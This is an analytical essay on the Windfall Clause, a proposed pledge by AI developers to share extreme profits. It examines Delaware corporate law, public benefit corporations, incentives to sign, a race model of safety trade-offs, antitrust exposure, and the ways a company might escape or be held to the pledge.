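Suppose the company earns its windfall, the first payment of $488 billion falls due, and a shareholder asks a Delaware court to block the payment. The shareholder would bring a derivative suit, a claim against the directors on the company's behalf.

The suit would probably be too late. Delaware judges normally give shareholders three years to make such a claim, counted from the alleged wrong even if the shareholders don't know about it. The shareholder might reply that each payment is a new wrong. O'Keefe and colleagues cite *Kahn v. Seaboard* against this. Seaboard signed a ten-year shipping contract in 1986, and a shareholder sued in 1990, claiming that the people who controlled the company had used the contract to enrich themselves. The judge held that any wrong had happened in 1986. Unless a court cancelled the contract, the payments under it were "legal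 obligations, not wrongs".

A pledge signed in 2019 would therefore have been safe from most shareholder suits by 2022, nearly four decades before the first payment in the example. The time limit protects the pledge less if the windfall comes quickly. If the first payment came four years after signing, shareholders could sue until a year before it, when the company's prospects might be obvious. Courts can also pause the time limit while directors conceal what they have done, so the company should publish the full contract as soon as it signs.

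If the suit was in time, the shareholder would have to pass a three-part test to get a permanent injunction:

1. The directors really did breach their duty.
2. Without the order, the company would suffer harm that money could not repair.
3. Fairness to everyone involved favours the order.

Whether there was a breach would depend entirely on the odds and the expected benefits at the time of signing. A $488 billion loss is purely financial and easy to calculate, which would normally rule out an injunction. But Delaware courts seem to treat any threatened breach of fiduciary duty as irreparable harm, so a shareholder who had proved the breach would probably meet the harm requirement too.

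O'Keefe and colleagues therefore rely on fairness to the distributor, an outsider with a contract. Their main example is a lawsuit over the sale of El Paso, an energy company, to its rival Kinder Morgan. The judge thought El Paso's shareholders would probably win on the merits and were likely to suffer irreparable harm, but refused to rewrite the merger agreement because Kinder Morgan had never agreed to the terms the shareholders wanted. In another case, a judge refused to undo a completed merger because the buyer had acted in good faith, even though the acquired bank's shareholders had received misleading information.

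In *Revlon*, by contrast, the court blocked promises that the board had made by contract. The board was fighting a hostile bid and had given a friendlier bidder an option to buy valuable parts of the company, along with a fee if their deal failed. The court seems to have ruled differently because this bidder had helped to shut out its rival, so it was hardly an innocent party.

O'Keefe and colleagues are too confident in concluding that a Delaware court "will not enjoin" the payments. The cases they cite are mostly about mergers, where the other side was paying for what it received. A judge would have less sympathy for a distributor that paid one dollar, although the people waiting for its help would count in its favour. The distributor should also be clearly independent. If the chief executive founded it, or if it knew that the board had ignored its own advisers, it would look more like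 the friendly bidder in Revlon. This argument would not help Anthropic's proposed public benefit fund, because Anthropic would own the fund.

### Whether paying could be unlawful when signing was not

O'Keefe and colleagues argue that directors may lawfully sign because the expected cost is small. But in a footnote they point out that once the windfall comes, the cost is certain and huge, and a gift of that size might be unreasonable. If so, a contract would require the directors in, say, 2060 to pay even though their fiduciary duty forbade it.

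They see two possible rules. One is that directors can never promise something that might one day conflict with their duty, however unlikely that is. The other is that a payment is lawful whenever it follows from a promise that was reasonable at the time. They prefer the second because companies constantly make bets that may turn out badly. An insurer's directors, for example, would be in an impossible position if they could lawfully sell hurricane cover but not pay claims after a hurricane.

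Under an ordinary contract, a company that pays what it owes is settling a debt. Refusing would expose it to damages of about the same amount, so paying leaves shareholders no worse off than the promise already did. The same is true of an insurer paying a claim, but an insurer has collected premiums. If the distributor gave the company nothing in return and depended on a rule that makes charitable pledges binding, a judge could more easily see the payment as a gift and review its size at the time of payment. Giving the company something of real value in return would therefore protect the pledge against shareholder challenges as well as against the company's refusal to pay.

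Delaware law also gives some support to the first answer. In a 1994 takeover case, *Paramount v. QVC*, the state's Supreme Court held that a contract term is unenforceable if it requires directors to act against their fiduciary duties. A broad reading of that rule could make almost any long-term promise unenforceable. But two years later, in *Grimes v. Donald*, a case about a chief executive's employment contract, the same court held that directors do not abandon their authority merely because a decision limits what later boards can do. Companies rely on that understanding when they sign thirty-year leases and issue long-term bonds.

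So the successors are allowed to pay, and the company is obliged to. The directors themselves are under less pressure, because the contract binds the company, and a board that refused to pay after taking careful advice would probably not be personally liable to the distributor. Its members would have to choose between paying and being sued, with shareholders urging them to fight, and they would be more tempted to refuse the larger the sum owed.

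### Public benefit corporations

Anthropic and OpenAI have a legal form that makes it easier for their directors to sign such a pledge. Both are public benefit corporations, for-profit companies that name a public purpose in their charters. Anthropic's is the responsible development of advanced AI for the long-term benefit of humanity. OpenAI's business took this form in October 2025, under the control of a nonprofit foundation. Delaware law requires directors of these companies to balance the shareholders' financial interests, the interests of people materially affected by the company's conduct, and the public purpose.

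Being a public benefit corporation removes most of the difficulty that *eBay v. Newmark* creates. Chancellor Chandler held craigslist's directors to the duties of an ordinary for-profit corporation because that was the form they had chosen. The directors of a public benefit corporation could defend a windfall pledge as a direct way to serve humanity, without proving that the shareholders would get their money back. The statute protects their decision about how to balance the shareholders' interests against the public benefit if they were informed and had no personal interest in it, unless no person of sound judgment would approve it. A pledge of an eighth of the company's value should pass, but a pledge of nearly all of it might not, since the shareholders' interests still count. Few court decisions show where the limit is.

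The same freedom allows directors to promise nothing. Under Delaware's statute, the company's stated purpose does not give them a duty to members of the public. A translator who lost work to an AI system could not sue Anthropic for keeping its windfall, even though the company's charter names humanity as the beneficiary. Only shareholders can sue over how directors balance competing interests, and they need to own at least 2% of the company or, if it is listed on a stock exchange, shares worth at least $2 million if that is less. Shareholders can also vote to turn the company back into an ordinary corporation, by a simple majority unless its charter requires more. That change would end a general commitment to benefit humanity but not a signed pledge, because the company would remain the same legal entity.

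Anthropic's listing in November 2026 made these suits much easier to bring. Shareholders would otherwise need a 2% stake to sue, which would have been worth $35 billion at the company's first-day value of $1.75 trillion. Now a shareholder or group of shareholders needs only $2 million in stock. They could claim that the directors neglected the public purpose or that they were too generous to it. The second claim seems more likely because investors have the most money at stake.

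The listing also affects who could challenge a pledge. Delaware generally lets shareholders bring a derivative suit only if they owned shares when the directors made the disputed decision. Investors who bought in the listing could not challenge a pledge that Anthropic had signed before it. If Anthropic signed one now, any of its public shareholders could sue. The board could protect itself by holding a shareholder vote, as Anthropic planned to do for its public benefit fund, because judges rarely interfere with a decision that informed and disinterested shareholders have approved.

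Federal law also forbids a listed company to mislead investors, so its directors could not safely tell a judge that a windfall was remote while telling the market that it was likely. A pledge made before listing avoids much of this trouble, because the prospectus can describe it and investors can pay less for the shares. OpenAI, which was also preparing to list in October 2026, could still make a pledge before it lists.

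### Chinese companies

O'Keefe and colleagues also looked briefly at China, but warned that none of them was an expert on its law. They thought a pledge might be easier to justify there because the Company Law required companies to "bear social responsibilities", although courts could not enforce that duty. A revised law, in force since July 2024, goes a little further by asking companies to take full account of the interests of employees, consumers and the environment, and encouraging them to take part in public welfare work. Directors still owe duties of loyalty and diligence to the company. Chinese companies can deduct charitable gifts of up to 12% of annual profit, slightly more than American ones, and can carry any excess forward for three years. None of this shows how a Chinese court would treat a promise to give hundreds of billions of dollars to a distributor abroad. Sending the money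 out of the country might also require the government's permission.

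## Why a company would sign, and what that does to competition

Directors of an ordinary corporation need a business reason to sign a windfall pledge. O'Keefe and colleagues argue that signing could win goodwill, help the company recruit, and make governments less likely to seize its profits or tax them heavily. Most of their evidence comes from corporate giving, where companies spend money now, so it may not carry over to a promise that might never cost anything.

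### Goodwill and recruitment

Some studies find that companies with a better social record also do better financially. O'Keefe and colleagues describe a "virtuous cycle" in which a good reputation brings in money and the company spends some of it on more good works. But profitable companies also have more to give away, which could explain the pattern. O'Keefe and colleagues expect gains only if people believe that the company intends to pay, and expect them to be largest for well-known companies that sell directly to the public.

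One argument for signing concerns recruitment. In Norway, companies with a strong reputation for social responsibility paid 38% lower wages than companies with a poor one, according to *Is corporate social responsibility associated with lower wages?* (Nyborg and Zhang, 2011). Nyborg and Zhang combined official wage records for about 109,000 full-time employees with surveys in which students and young professionals named up to five ideal employers and ticked the qualities they associated with each. A company's score was the share of respondents who named it that also ticked social responsibility.

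The 38% is the estimated gap between a company that all its admirers linked to social responsibility and one that none of its admirers did. No company scored above 88%. Low-scoring companies did not have poor reputations, because Nyborg and Zhang included only employers that at least four people had named as ideal.

The gap shrinks to 24% among companies in the same industry, and to 21% after also accounting for qualities such as innovation and good management. In the fullest comparison, it is 18% for men and about 6% for women. Companies' scores also differ much less in practice than the full range from nobody to everybody. Their standard deviation was about 18 percentage points, so a company one standard deviation above the average would pay men roughly 3% less.

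The study also does not show that reputation caused the lower pay. Nyborg and Zhang also did a preliminary analysis of the wages that about 3,000 young professionals a year reported in the surveys, and found no clear relationship between reputation and pay.

Other evidence suggests that some people will give up money to work for a group they approve of. IZA World of Labor's *Do responsible employers attract responsible employees?*, a later review by Nyborg, describes an experiment in which people could join a group that paid each member 50 kroner extra or one that sent the same sum to the Red Cross. Those who chose the Red Cross groups shared more of their own money with their fellow members, and they kept sharing while cooperation collapsed in the other groups. According to Columbia Business School, Vanessa Burbano found that top performers were the most willing to accept lower pay from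 a company that advertises its social commitments. Nyborg warns that this research is at an early stage, and that a company with lower wages is not necessarily more profitable, since responsible behaviour also costs money.

AI developers commonly pay their researchers partly in shares, so the pledge also cuts the pay of the people it is supposed to attract. If a company's value came entirely from its chance of a windfall, the pledge might reduce that value by about an eighth, as in the earlier example. A researcher with $4 million of its shares would then lose $500,000.

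### Protection from governments

A company that earned trillions while millions of people lost their jobs would face strong pressure for new taxes or nationalisation. O'Keefe and colleagues argue that if the pledge replaces a tax the company would have paid anyway, the company gets credit for generosity at no extra cost. Signing might also make the company safer abroad, because a government that seized a company committed to sharing its profits with the world would anger every other country expecting a share.

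At least one company has tried to give away profits because it feared criticism and nationalisation. Union Minière du Haut-Katanga, which mined uranium in the Belgian Congo, made huge profits during the development of the atomic bomb. In 1946, it offered the colonial government a cheque for social welfare worth between $22 million and $109 million in 2015 dollars. The governor declined it because accepting would have drawn attention to the size of the profits.

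A windfall pledge could lead politicians to conclude that the signatory expects to become a giant, and to start planning how to control it. O'Keefe and colleagues reply that signing is evidence of the opposite, since responsible managers are most willing to sign when a windfall is unlikely, but they concede that the public may not reason this way.

It is unclear how much a pledge would protect a company in 2026. The Sanders bill would take half the shares of the largest AI companies whether or not they had signed a pledge. If one company's pledge did calm the public, rivals that had promised nothing would also face less pressure.

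### The likeliest winners have the least reason to sign

Goodwill and cheaper recruitment are worth about the same to a company whether its chance of a windfall is 1% or 20%, but the pledge costs far more when a windfall is likely and near. In the earlier calculations, the pledge cost $649 million for a company with a 1% chance of a windfall 41 years away, and $640 billion for one with a 20% chance four years away. If a developer that spends $5 billion a year on pay could cut that by 3% by signing, it would save $150 million a year. That saving would be worth about $1.5 billion today if it lasted forever and the discount rate were 10%, which is more than twice the cost of the first pledge but only about 0.2% of the cost of the second.

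The companies most willing to sign are the ones least likely to have to pay. If one company has a 40% chance of earning the windfall and nine others have a 1% chance each, and only the nine sign, the pledge covers less than a fifth of the total chance that any of the ten earns it.

O'Keefe and colleagues argue that even a company with good odds of a windfall has reason to sign, because without a pledge it might lose the money to taxes or nationalisation. They add that the benefits start on signing, while the large payments come later. The argument about timing is weak for a company that expects its windfall in four years. The argument about governments is stronger, because the sum they might take grows with the windfall, as does the cost of the pledge. Whether a leading company signs would depend mainly on how much its directors fear expropriation and whether they think a pledge would prevent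 it.

O'Keefe and colleagues also describe signing as a "convincing, costly signal" that a company means to develop AI ethically. That fits badly with their argument that signing is cheap, and few boards would sign if it were expensive.

### Whether investors would go elsewhere

Investors have a reason to prefer companies that have not signed, since those companies can offer them all of a windfall. If the more public-spirited developers signed and then struggled to raise money, the pledge would make a less public-spirited developer more likely to win. O'Keefe and colleagues say that if such perverse effects are unavoidable, the pledge may not be worth pursuing. Their best reply is the arrangement described earlier, in which the company pays in shares and new investors get preferred shares.

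A former equity analyst replied on an online forum that this changes very little. A company that owes $1 billion in cash can raise it by selling $1 billion of shares, and a company that has to issue shares can use cash to buy back the same number, so the form of payment hardly matters. Ranking ahead of the distributor doesn't help investors much either, because priority matters in a bankruptcy and a bankrupt company has no windfall to share. Investors in an AI developer care about how much they receive if it succeeds, which is when the pledge would reduce their returns.

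The company could instead exempt all shares it issues after signing. If it had 80 shares when it signed and then sold 10 more, the most it could owe would fall from 50% of profit to 44.4%. That would satisfy new investors, but a start-up sells shares many times before it lists on the stock market and also pays its staff in shares. By the time it lists, the pledge might cover 1% of the company, and the company could buy back the remaining original shares.

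Later feedback on the proposal favoured giving the distributor a special class of shares at signing, to be held by a trust. These shares would rank behind all the others and be worth little unless the company became enormously profitable. New investors could then see the claim and allow for it in the price they pay, but the pledge would not be cheaper.

The handicap may still be tolerable. Suppose two rivals are each worth $100 billion, and one signs a pledge that lowers its value to $87.5 billion. If each then raises $10 billion by selling new shares, the signatory gives up 10.3% of its ownership and its rival gives up 9.1%. New investors in the signatory pay a lower price and can expect a normal return, so the cost falls on those who owned it when it signed. A bigger problem is that the signatory keeps only 50 or 80 cents of each extra dollar of windfall profit before tax, so its rival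 can justify spending more on the same research.

### A model of the race

If every serious competitor signed, investors would have no better alternative. Bova, Müller and Harack (2021), in *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause*, argue that such a pledge would also make the race to build advanced AI less dangerous. They start from a 2016 model by Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman in which several companies race to build transformative AI and only one wins.

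Each company's capability is a random number between 0 and a maximum called mu. The company then chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1, which is the probability that its system will not cause a disaster if it wins. Safety slows a company down, so its score is its capability minus its safety, and the company with the highest score wins.

If there is no disaster, the winner gets a payoff of 1 and each loser gets 1 − e, where e is enmity, or how much a company minds a rival winning. A disaster gives everyone 0. At e = 0 a company doesn't care who wins, and at e = 1 losing is as bad as a disaster.

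Suppose two companies have capabilities of 1.2 and 1.0, both know this, and e is 0.5. If the leader chooses a safety of 0.4, its rival can expect 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.2 from losing, so the rival would want to win only with a safety above 0.2. But a safety of 0.2 gives the rival a score of 0.8, which only ties with the leader's. It would need a safety below 0.2 to overtake, so it has nothing to gain by doing so. If the leader chose any higher safety, the rival could overtake it and be better off.

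The leader's safety therefore equals the gap in capability divided by enmity, up to a maximum of 1, so closer races are more dangerous. Here safety is 0.2 ÷ 0.5 = 0.4, which means the race has a 60% chance of ending in disaster, though both companies understand the risk.

Bova and colleagues add a promise by every company to donate a share of the prize if it wins. They call the companies' dislike of where the money goes donation enmity. At 0, a donation is as good as keeping the money, and at 1, it is as bad as a disaster. If the companies pledge a share t and their donation enmity is d, the payoffs without a disaster are:

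- winner: (1 − t) + t(1 − d)
- loser: (1 − t)(1 − e) + t(1 − d)

The donation is worth the same to both companies, so a larger pledge narrows the difference between winning and losing. If they pledge everything, each gets 1 − d no matter who wins. Neither has a reason to cut corners, and the model predicts perfect safety.

Suppose two companies race without a pledge, with a maximum capability of 2 and an enmity of 0.5. In 56% of races, the gap in capability is at least 0.5 and the leader is perfectly safe. In the other races, the leader's safety averages 0.48. Expected safety over all races is about 0.77, which means a 23% chance of disaster. Before the companies know who is ahead, each has an even chance of winning, so each has an expected payoff of 0.5 × 0.77 + 0.5 × (0.5 × 0.77), or about 0.58.

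If both companies pledge the entire prize, each gets 1 − d for certain. This is more than 0.58 when d is below about 0.42, so both gain from the pledge if a donated prize is worth more than about 58% as much to them as one they keep.

The highest donation enmity at which companies would accept a full pledge rises when the race is more dangerous, as the formulas of Bova and colleagues show:

| Companies | Maximum capability | Enmity | Expected safety without a pledge | Expected payoff without a pledge | Highest acceptable donation enmity |
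|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 0.5 | 0.77 | 0.58 | 0.42 |
| 5 | 2 | 0.5 | 0.55 | 0.33 | 0.67 |
| 2 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.58 | 0.44 | 0.56 |
| 2 | 2 | 0.9 | 0.62 | 0.34 | 0.66 |

With five companies, the limit is 0.67, which is higher than their enmity of 0.5. The race is so dangerous without a pledge that they would accept a full one even if they would rather a rival kept the prize than the chosen recipient got it.

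The Windfall Clause itself would improve safety much less, because a company whose profit equals 2% of world GDP would owe only about a tenth of that profit. In the model's two-company case, with a donation enmity of 0.2, pledging a tenth of the prize raises expected safety from 0.77 to 0.79, and pledging half raises it to 0.87. The model also assumes that the winner can give away any part of the prize. But under a windfall pledge the winner shares money and keeps control of the technology, so companies that want power would still have a reason to race.

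### Signing early and signing late

In these calculations the companies sign an early pledge, before anyone knows who is ahead. Bova and colleagues also consider a late pledge, which companies sign once they know each other's capabilities. A late pledge can be smaller because the companies can fit it to their race. With capabilities of 1.2 and 1.0 and a donation enmity of 0.4, a pledge of 71% is just enough to make the leader perfectly safe. It raises the leader's expected payoff from 0.40 to 0.71 and the other company's from 0.20 to 0.57.

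Late pledges are often easier to agree on. Bova and colleagues calculate that, in the two-company case, the highest acceptable donation enmity averages about 0.59 for a late pledge and 0.42 for an early one. They conclude that an early pledge is credible, because companies that signed one would not want to leave after learning their positions.

That conclusion is too strong. A leader that would be perfectly safe anyway gains nothing from a pledge and would accept only a pledge of zero, but the average counts every such race as having a limit of 0.5. These make up 56% of two-company races. The average is also for a pledge that the companies design after learning their positions, whereas companies that signed early are committed to giving away everything. With a donation enmity of 0.4, the leader gets 0.6 under that full pledge, so it would prefer no pledge if its safety without one would be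 above 0.6, which happens in 72% of races. The company that is behind always prefers to keep the pledge.

Even in races that nobody wants to leave, the result applies only while companies are still racing. The model ends when one company wins and assumes that the winner then pays. A winner with a donation enmity of 0.4 would get 1 by breaking a full pledge and 0.6 by keeping it. Bova and colleagues call this the largest worry about credibility and reply that companies have a lot to gain from finding a way to commit themselves. That gives companies a motive to solve the problem but doesn't solve it. If they expect the winner to refuse to pay, the pledge won't make them any more careful during the race.

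### If chief executives control the donations

Larks (2023) argues in *A Windfall Clause for CEO could worsen AI race dynamics*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, that the pledge could even make the race worse. A chief executive normally has little freedom to spend the company's profits, because the board oversees large decisions and the money belongs to shareholders. Larks expects that under a windfall pledge, managers would in practice choose where the donations went. They couldn't buy yachts with the money, but very rich people often care more about politics, and they might value a fund for political causes nearly as much as personal wealth.

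Suppose a founder owns 10% of a company that has pledged half of its profit. Without the pledge, the founder gets $10 of every $100. With it, the founder gets $5 and decides who receives another $50. The pledge makes winning more attractive to this founder if directing a dollar of donations is worth more to them than ten cents of personal money.

The pledge also leaves the chief executives who lose the race worse off. They probably own some of the winner's shares through ordinary investments, and the gains would have been a consolation. The pledge gives part of those gains to causes that a rival picked.

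In the model's terms, Larks rejects the assumption that winners and losers feel the same about the donation. Suppose both companies pledge everything and the winner controls the money, so its donation enmity is 0. If the loser's donation enmity is 0.5, the winner gets 1 and the loser gets 0.5, as they would without a pledge, and expected safety stays at 0.77. If the loser's donation enmity is 0.8, because it dislikes the winner's causes more than the winner's profits, expected safety falls to 0.65.

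The distributors that O'Keefe and colleagues sketched would be independent of the company, which should prevent this. When a commenter pointed this out, Larks replied that the post was about what attempts to carry out the proposal would probably look like. Larks knew of no signatory that had set up a legally binding trust, and expected managers to strongly influence the design of any such trust. Board oversight would not help much, because founders of technology companies often have shares with extra votes or fill their boards with friends.

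A better remedy is to name the beneficiaries in advance. Larks considers several, including equal cash payments to everyone alive and a transfer to the US government, and finds none ideal. Every signatory also needs to name the same ones, because if each company chose its own cause, its chief executive would still want to win to fund it. With a common recipient, the donation goes to the same place whoever wins, as Bova and colleagues assumed. A separate fund that each company owns, like the one Anthropic proposed in October 2026, would be much closer to what Larks fears.

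### When every competitor has to sign

Bova and colleagues assume that all the competitors sign. They suggest an assurance contract, under which a company owes nothing unless all its rivals sign too. This makes signing safe, but it also gives each company a veto. If five companies each had an independent 90% chance of signing, all five would sign only 59% of the time. The company most likely to refuse is one that is already far ahead. The drafters would also have to decide who counts as a competitor, and whether that includes Chinese developers and companies that don't exist yet.

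An assurance contract also raises an antitrust problem, because a promise that depends on rivals making the same promise looks like an agreement among competitors. O'Keefe and colleagues note that the US Federal Trade Commission has accepted that joint social responsibility efforts can be valuable without harming competition. They also mention the "5 percent club" of the 1960s and 1970s, an informal group of leading American companies that each gave 5% of their pre-tax earnings to charity. But a pledge that works as Bova and colleagues intend would go beyond joint charity, because it would make companies compete less hard to be first.

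AI companies are already facing a lawsuit over this kind of cooperation. In September 2026, the Associated Press reported, four people who pay for AI chatbots sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google in a federal court in California (Huamani, 2026). They claim the companies illegally agreed to slow AI development, which would make the subscriptions less valuable. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had published an essay urging the industry to cooperate on slowing down, and the leaders of OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google DeepMind publicly agreed the same day.

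The plaintiffs do not object to a company deciding by itself to slow down or asking Congress or the White House for regulation, according to Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026). By the same reasoning, a developer could safely sign a windfall pledge on its own or lobby for a windfall tax. An assurance contract among the leading developers would be much more exposed to an antitrust claim. Even separate pledges could be risky if several companies announced them in response to a rival's public invitation, since the plaintiffs treat such public statements as evidence of an agreement.

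A pledge on the terms of the Windfall Clause would be easier to defend than a slowdown. It wouldn't limit what the companies sell or charge, and each would keep at least half of every extra dollar before tax. In the model, perfect safety requires a pledge of the entire prize when companies sign early. That pledge would remove the financial reward for winning, and a court could easily see that as a restraint on competition. Larks's list of beneficiaries includes the investors in all the AI developers, but Larks warns that including them would probably violate antitrust law. Under such a pledge, each company's owners would profit from their rivals' success.

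The government could remove the antitrust risk by approving the agreement. In his essay, Amodei hoped for an exception for safety talks, but the Trump administration rejected the idea, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI, and Google face antitrust lawsuit*. Without approval, a company that won the race and no longer wanted to pay could argue that the pledge was an illegal agreement among competitors and that no court should enforce it.

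## Why a pledge might not hold when the windfall comes

A company that no longer wants to share its windfall has arguments besides antitrust law. It gets much of the benefit of a pledge soon after signing, through goodwill and easier recruitment, but pays nearly all of the cost after a windfall. The directors in charge by then cannot earn that early goodwill again by paying.

Kydland and Prescott's *Rules Rather than Discretion* (1977) gives the standard economic account of why such promises can fail, a problem economists call time inconsistency. In one example, a government wants nobody to build houses on a flood plain, so it announces that it will never pay for dams there. But once people have built houses anyway, dams are worth their cost, and a government that cares about its citizens will build them. People foresee this, so they ignore the announcement. Even an honest, far-sighted government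 that makes the best decision available at each point ends up worse off than it would with a firm rule, such as a law against building on the plain.

The same reasoning weakens a windfall pledge before any money is due. If researchers and governments expect a future board to refuse payment, they have no reason to reward the company for signing. A company that wants the goodwill therefore has an interest in making a later refusal as hard as possible when it signs. It also has to guard against a more selfish temptation, since it would break its word to keep the money, whereas the government does so to help the people it warned.

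### Leike's ratio

In a 2020 critique of the Windfall Clause, AI safety researcher Jan Leike argued that a company trying to escape the clause could far outspend the lawyers who drafted it. Lawyers have to draft the clause before anyone knows whether a windfall will come, so they will have little money to do it with. Leike treated $10 million as an extremely generous budget. A company with $11 trillion of annual profit could rationally spend up to $10 trillion, a million times as much, on escaping the clause for a single year.

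Leike compared this with two lawsuits. In the 1990s, US states sued the tobacco companies over the cost of treating smokers, and the companies settled for $206 billion over 25 years. The states' legal fees exceeded $8 billion, so at a spending ratio of 1 to 1,000,000 the companies would have had about $8,000 for their defence. In the "McLibel" case, McDonald's sued two campaigners, a part-time bar worker and an unemployed postal worker, over leaflets criticising it. The campaigners spent about £30,000 over ten years, besides their own time and some free legal advice, while McDonald's reportedly spent several million dollars. Leike estimated that even this mismatch was smaller than 1 to 1,000. The campaigners lost, though the judge upheld some of their claims, and the European Court of Human Rights later ruled that their trial had been unfair. Leike concluded that there is no evidence that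 a legal system would work at a ratio of 1 to 1,000,000.

Leike's $10 trillion estimate is too high for one year's payment and too low for the whole contract. Under the 2020 schedule, a company with $11 trillion of profit in a $120 trillion world economy would owe 1% of $1.08 trillion and 20% of $9.8 trillion, a total of $1.97 trillion. That is about 200,000 times a $10 million drafting budget. But a ruling that voided the clause would also release the company from every later payment. By the method O'Keefe and colleagues used for their 2060 example, an endless series of such payments is worth about $20 trillion, or two million times the budget.

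One reply to Leike was that legal spending has diminishing returns. Once a company has hired the best lawyers and examined all the evidence, another billion dollars changes little, and the result depends on the judge and the facts. That is probably true in court but less true outside it, where money can also pay for new corporate structures, lobbying and years of delay. In Leike's example, raising the chance of escaping the pledge by one percentage point would be worth about $20 billion to the company, even if it avoided only one year's payment.

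The distributor also wouldn't have to fight with only $10 million, because once nearly $2 trillion was due, outside investors could pay for the lawsuit in return for part of the proceeds. A funder that put up $2 billion for 1% of the money could expect almost $10 billion back if the distributor had an even chance of winning. Leike's ratio is therefore most worrying at the drafting stage. The drafters have to close every gap in advance, because the company needs to find only one, and the distributor can't use later funding to rewrite a contract that both sides have signed.

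### Escape routes

O'Keefe and colleagues considered several ways a signatory might avoid its pledge, and admitted that others probably remain. It could, for example, book its windfall in a related company that has not signed, much as American firms for years put off tax on foreign profits by leaving them in subsidiaries abroad. To prevent this, O'Keefe and colleagues would make the clause cover the parent company and add up the profits of everything it owns, in any country.

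The clause is harder to apply if the company splits up. A signatory with profits equal to 9% of world GDP could cut what it owes by about 95% by splitting into ten equal companies and giving their shares to its shareholders, because each company would stay in the 1% bracket. To prevent this, the contract would have to bind all ten companies and keep adding their profits together. Even then, it could not bind a new company founded by the signatory's best researchers after they left.

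A signatory might also pay out its windfall as dividends before the distributor could collect. The company would still owe the same amount, because dividends come out of profit it has already counted, but it might have nothing left to pay with. O'Keefe and colleagues answer that a company may pay dividends only out of its surplus, roughly what remains after its debts, and that a binding pledge is one of those debts. *England & Wales & Windfalls* reaches a similar conclusion about English law. Delaware also makes directors personally liable for unlawful dividends. These protections don't cover a pledge that is only a public statement, because it doesn't create a debt.

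Selling the technology to a company that has not signed is harder to prevent. O'Keefe and colleagues argue that the seller would gain nothing, because the sale price counts as profit, but they assume that the pledge takes the same share whether or not the company sells. Under the 2020 schedule, the share depends on how much profit the company makes each year. In the world economy of 2026, a company that sold its technology for $5 trillion at once would owe about $756 billion. If it licensed the technology for $1 trillion a year over five years and earned nothing else, it would owe about $44 billion in total.

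Because the brackets are annual, a company could use the same trick without any sale. A company that earns 2% of world GDP in one year owes about twelve times as much as one that earns 1% in each of two years, so at 2026 values it could save about $244 billion by spreading the profit. Moving that much profit between years would be conspicuous, but even with smaller shifts, the company would save 19 cents on every dollar it moved from a year above the 1% threshold to a year with room below it. It might bring forward next year's research spending or put off a delivery until January. Averaging profit over several years would remove most of the gain.

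### Breach, renegotiation and political override

In all these cases, the company arranges its affairs to owe less. It could instead refuse a payment that is due, persuade the distributor to accept less, or get help from a government, and each option depends on different people.

| Way out | What happens | Whom the company depends on |
|---|---|---|
| Avoidance | The company arranges its business so that it owes less | Its own lawyers and accountants, unless a judge finds bad faith |
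| Breach | The company refuses to pay what it owes | A court that excuses it or cannot make it pay |
| Renegotiation | The distributor agrees to take less | The distributor's managers |
| Political override | A new law cancels or blocks the payment | Legislators |

A company that refused to pay would need a legal excuse. Under the doctrine of impracticability, American courts sometimes release a party from a contract when an event that both sides had assumed would not happen makes performance extremely difficult. O'Keefe's *Stable Agreements in Turbulent Times* surveys this doctrine among other legal tools for agreements that have to survive the arrival of advanced AI. Ordinary hardship isn't enough to release a party. In one standard illustration, a shipowner agrees to carry wheat from Texas to Iran for a fixed price, and fighting closes the Suez Canal while the ship is at sea. The owner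 still has to deliver, although the voyage around Africa is 13,000 miles instead of 10,000. A windfall would be an even weaker excuse, because the pledge provides for it.

A company could also weaken its pledge more quietly, and without breaking the law, by renegotiating it. A distributor that thought it had a 70% chance of winning $488 billion in court could reasonably accept anything above about $342 billion, and managers who feared years without income might accept far less. O'Keefe warns that when bargaining power shifts sharply between signing and renegotiation, the weaker side may be unable to get similar terms again. After a windfall, the shift would almost certainly favour the company.

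A government could cancel the pledge. American courts normally release a party from a contract that a new law forbids it to perform, so if Congress banned large payments to foreign bodies on national security grounds, the company might owe nothing. This excuse is available only to a party that is not at fault, and the distributor could argue that a company that lobbied for the ban was at fault. The US Constitution would not clearly prevent such a law, because its clause against impairing contracts applies only to the states.

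A company with a windfall might also become too powerful for a court to enforce its pledge. O'Keefe and colleagues note that it could bribe or threaten judges, witnesses and legislators. They suggest choosing courts with a wide reach and a good record of enforcement, but concede that no single project can guarantee the rule of law. A company that earned $5 trillion a year would still need banks, power stations and data centres on some country's territory, so a determined government could probably collect the money. If no government could, a tax on the windfall would fail too.

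### Holding the company to its word

When outside enforcement weakens, people sometimes write contracts that both sides would rather keep than break. Paltseva, Toews and Troya-Martinez (2023), in *I'll Pay You Later*, studied oil and gas deals after 1967, when the major powers began to intervene militarily less and host governments could seize foreign companies' assets more easily. Investment, production and taxes all came later than before, so a government that seized the wells early would give up revenue still to come. The delay peaked at five years right after 1967 and disappeared as each company and government built up a relationship.

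Under a windfall pledge, by contrast, the company benefits first and pays last. To copy the oil deals, governments would have to give a signatory something valuable, such as permits or public contracts, in every year that it paid. Without that, the pledge has to rely on other mechanisms.

O'Keefe and colleagues included the 1% bracket partly to get companies used to paying. They cite research in which people who commit in advance give more to charity, but warn that it may not apply to companies. The habit would have to last even as payments grew sharply. If a company's profit rose from 1% to 2% of world GDP, its annual payment would rise 23-fold, from about $11.5 billion to $268 billion. An AI developer that makes losses would not form the habit, because it would have nothing to pay.

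**Shares handed over in advance** are a much stronger safeguard. If the distributor owns the same class of shares as everyone else, directors can't pay the other shareholders a dividend without paying the distributor too. O'Keefe and colleagues add that directors would owe the distributor fiduciary duties, as they do any shareholder. But the company could still keep its profits instead of paying dividends, and the shares would cost the existing owners something immediately.

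Money that the company sets aside at signing would be safer than a promise to cover the distributor's legal fees, because a company refusing to pay $488 billion could refuse to pay the fees as well. To reach a ratio of 1 to 1,000 in Leike's example, the distributor would need about $2 billion, roughly three times the expected cost of the whole pledge in the 2019 example. A smaller fund, with enough to start a lawsuit and attract outside investors, is more realistic. The contract could also let a second organisation sue if the distributor did nothing, like the "contract plaintiff" who would watch over the distributor's own managers.

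O'Keefe and colleagues also propose giving the distributor access to any AI system that would give the company an advantage in court. The distributor would then depend on its opponent's product for legal advice, so a rival developer's system of similar ability would be a better choice.

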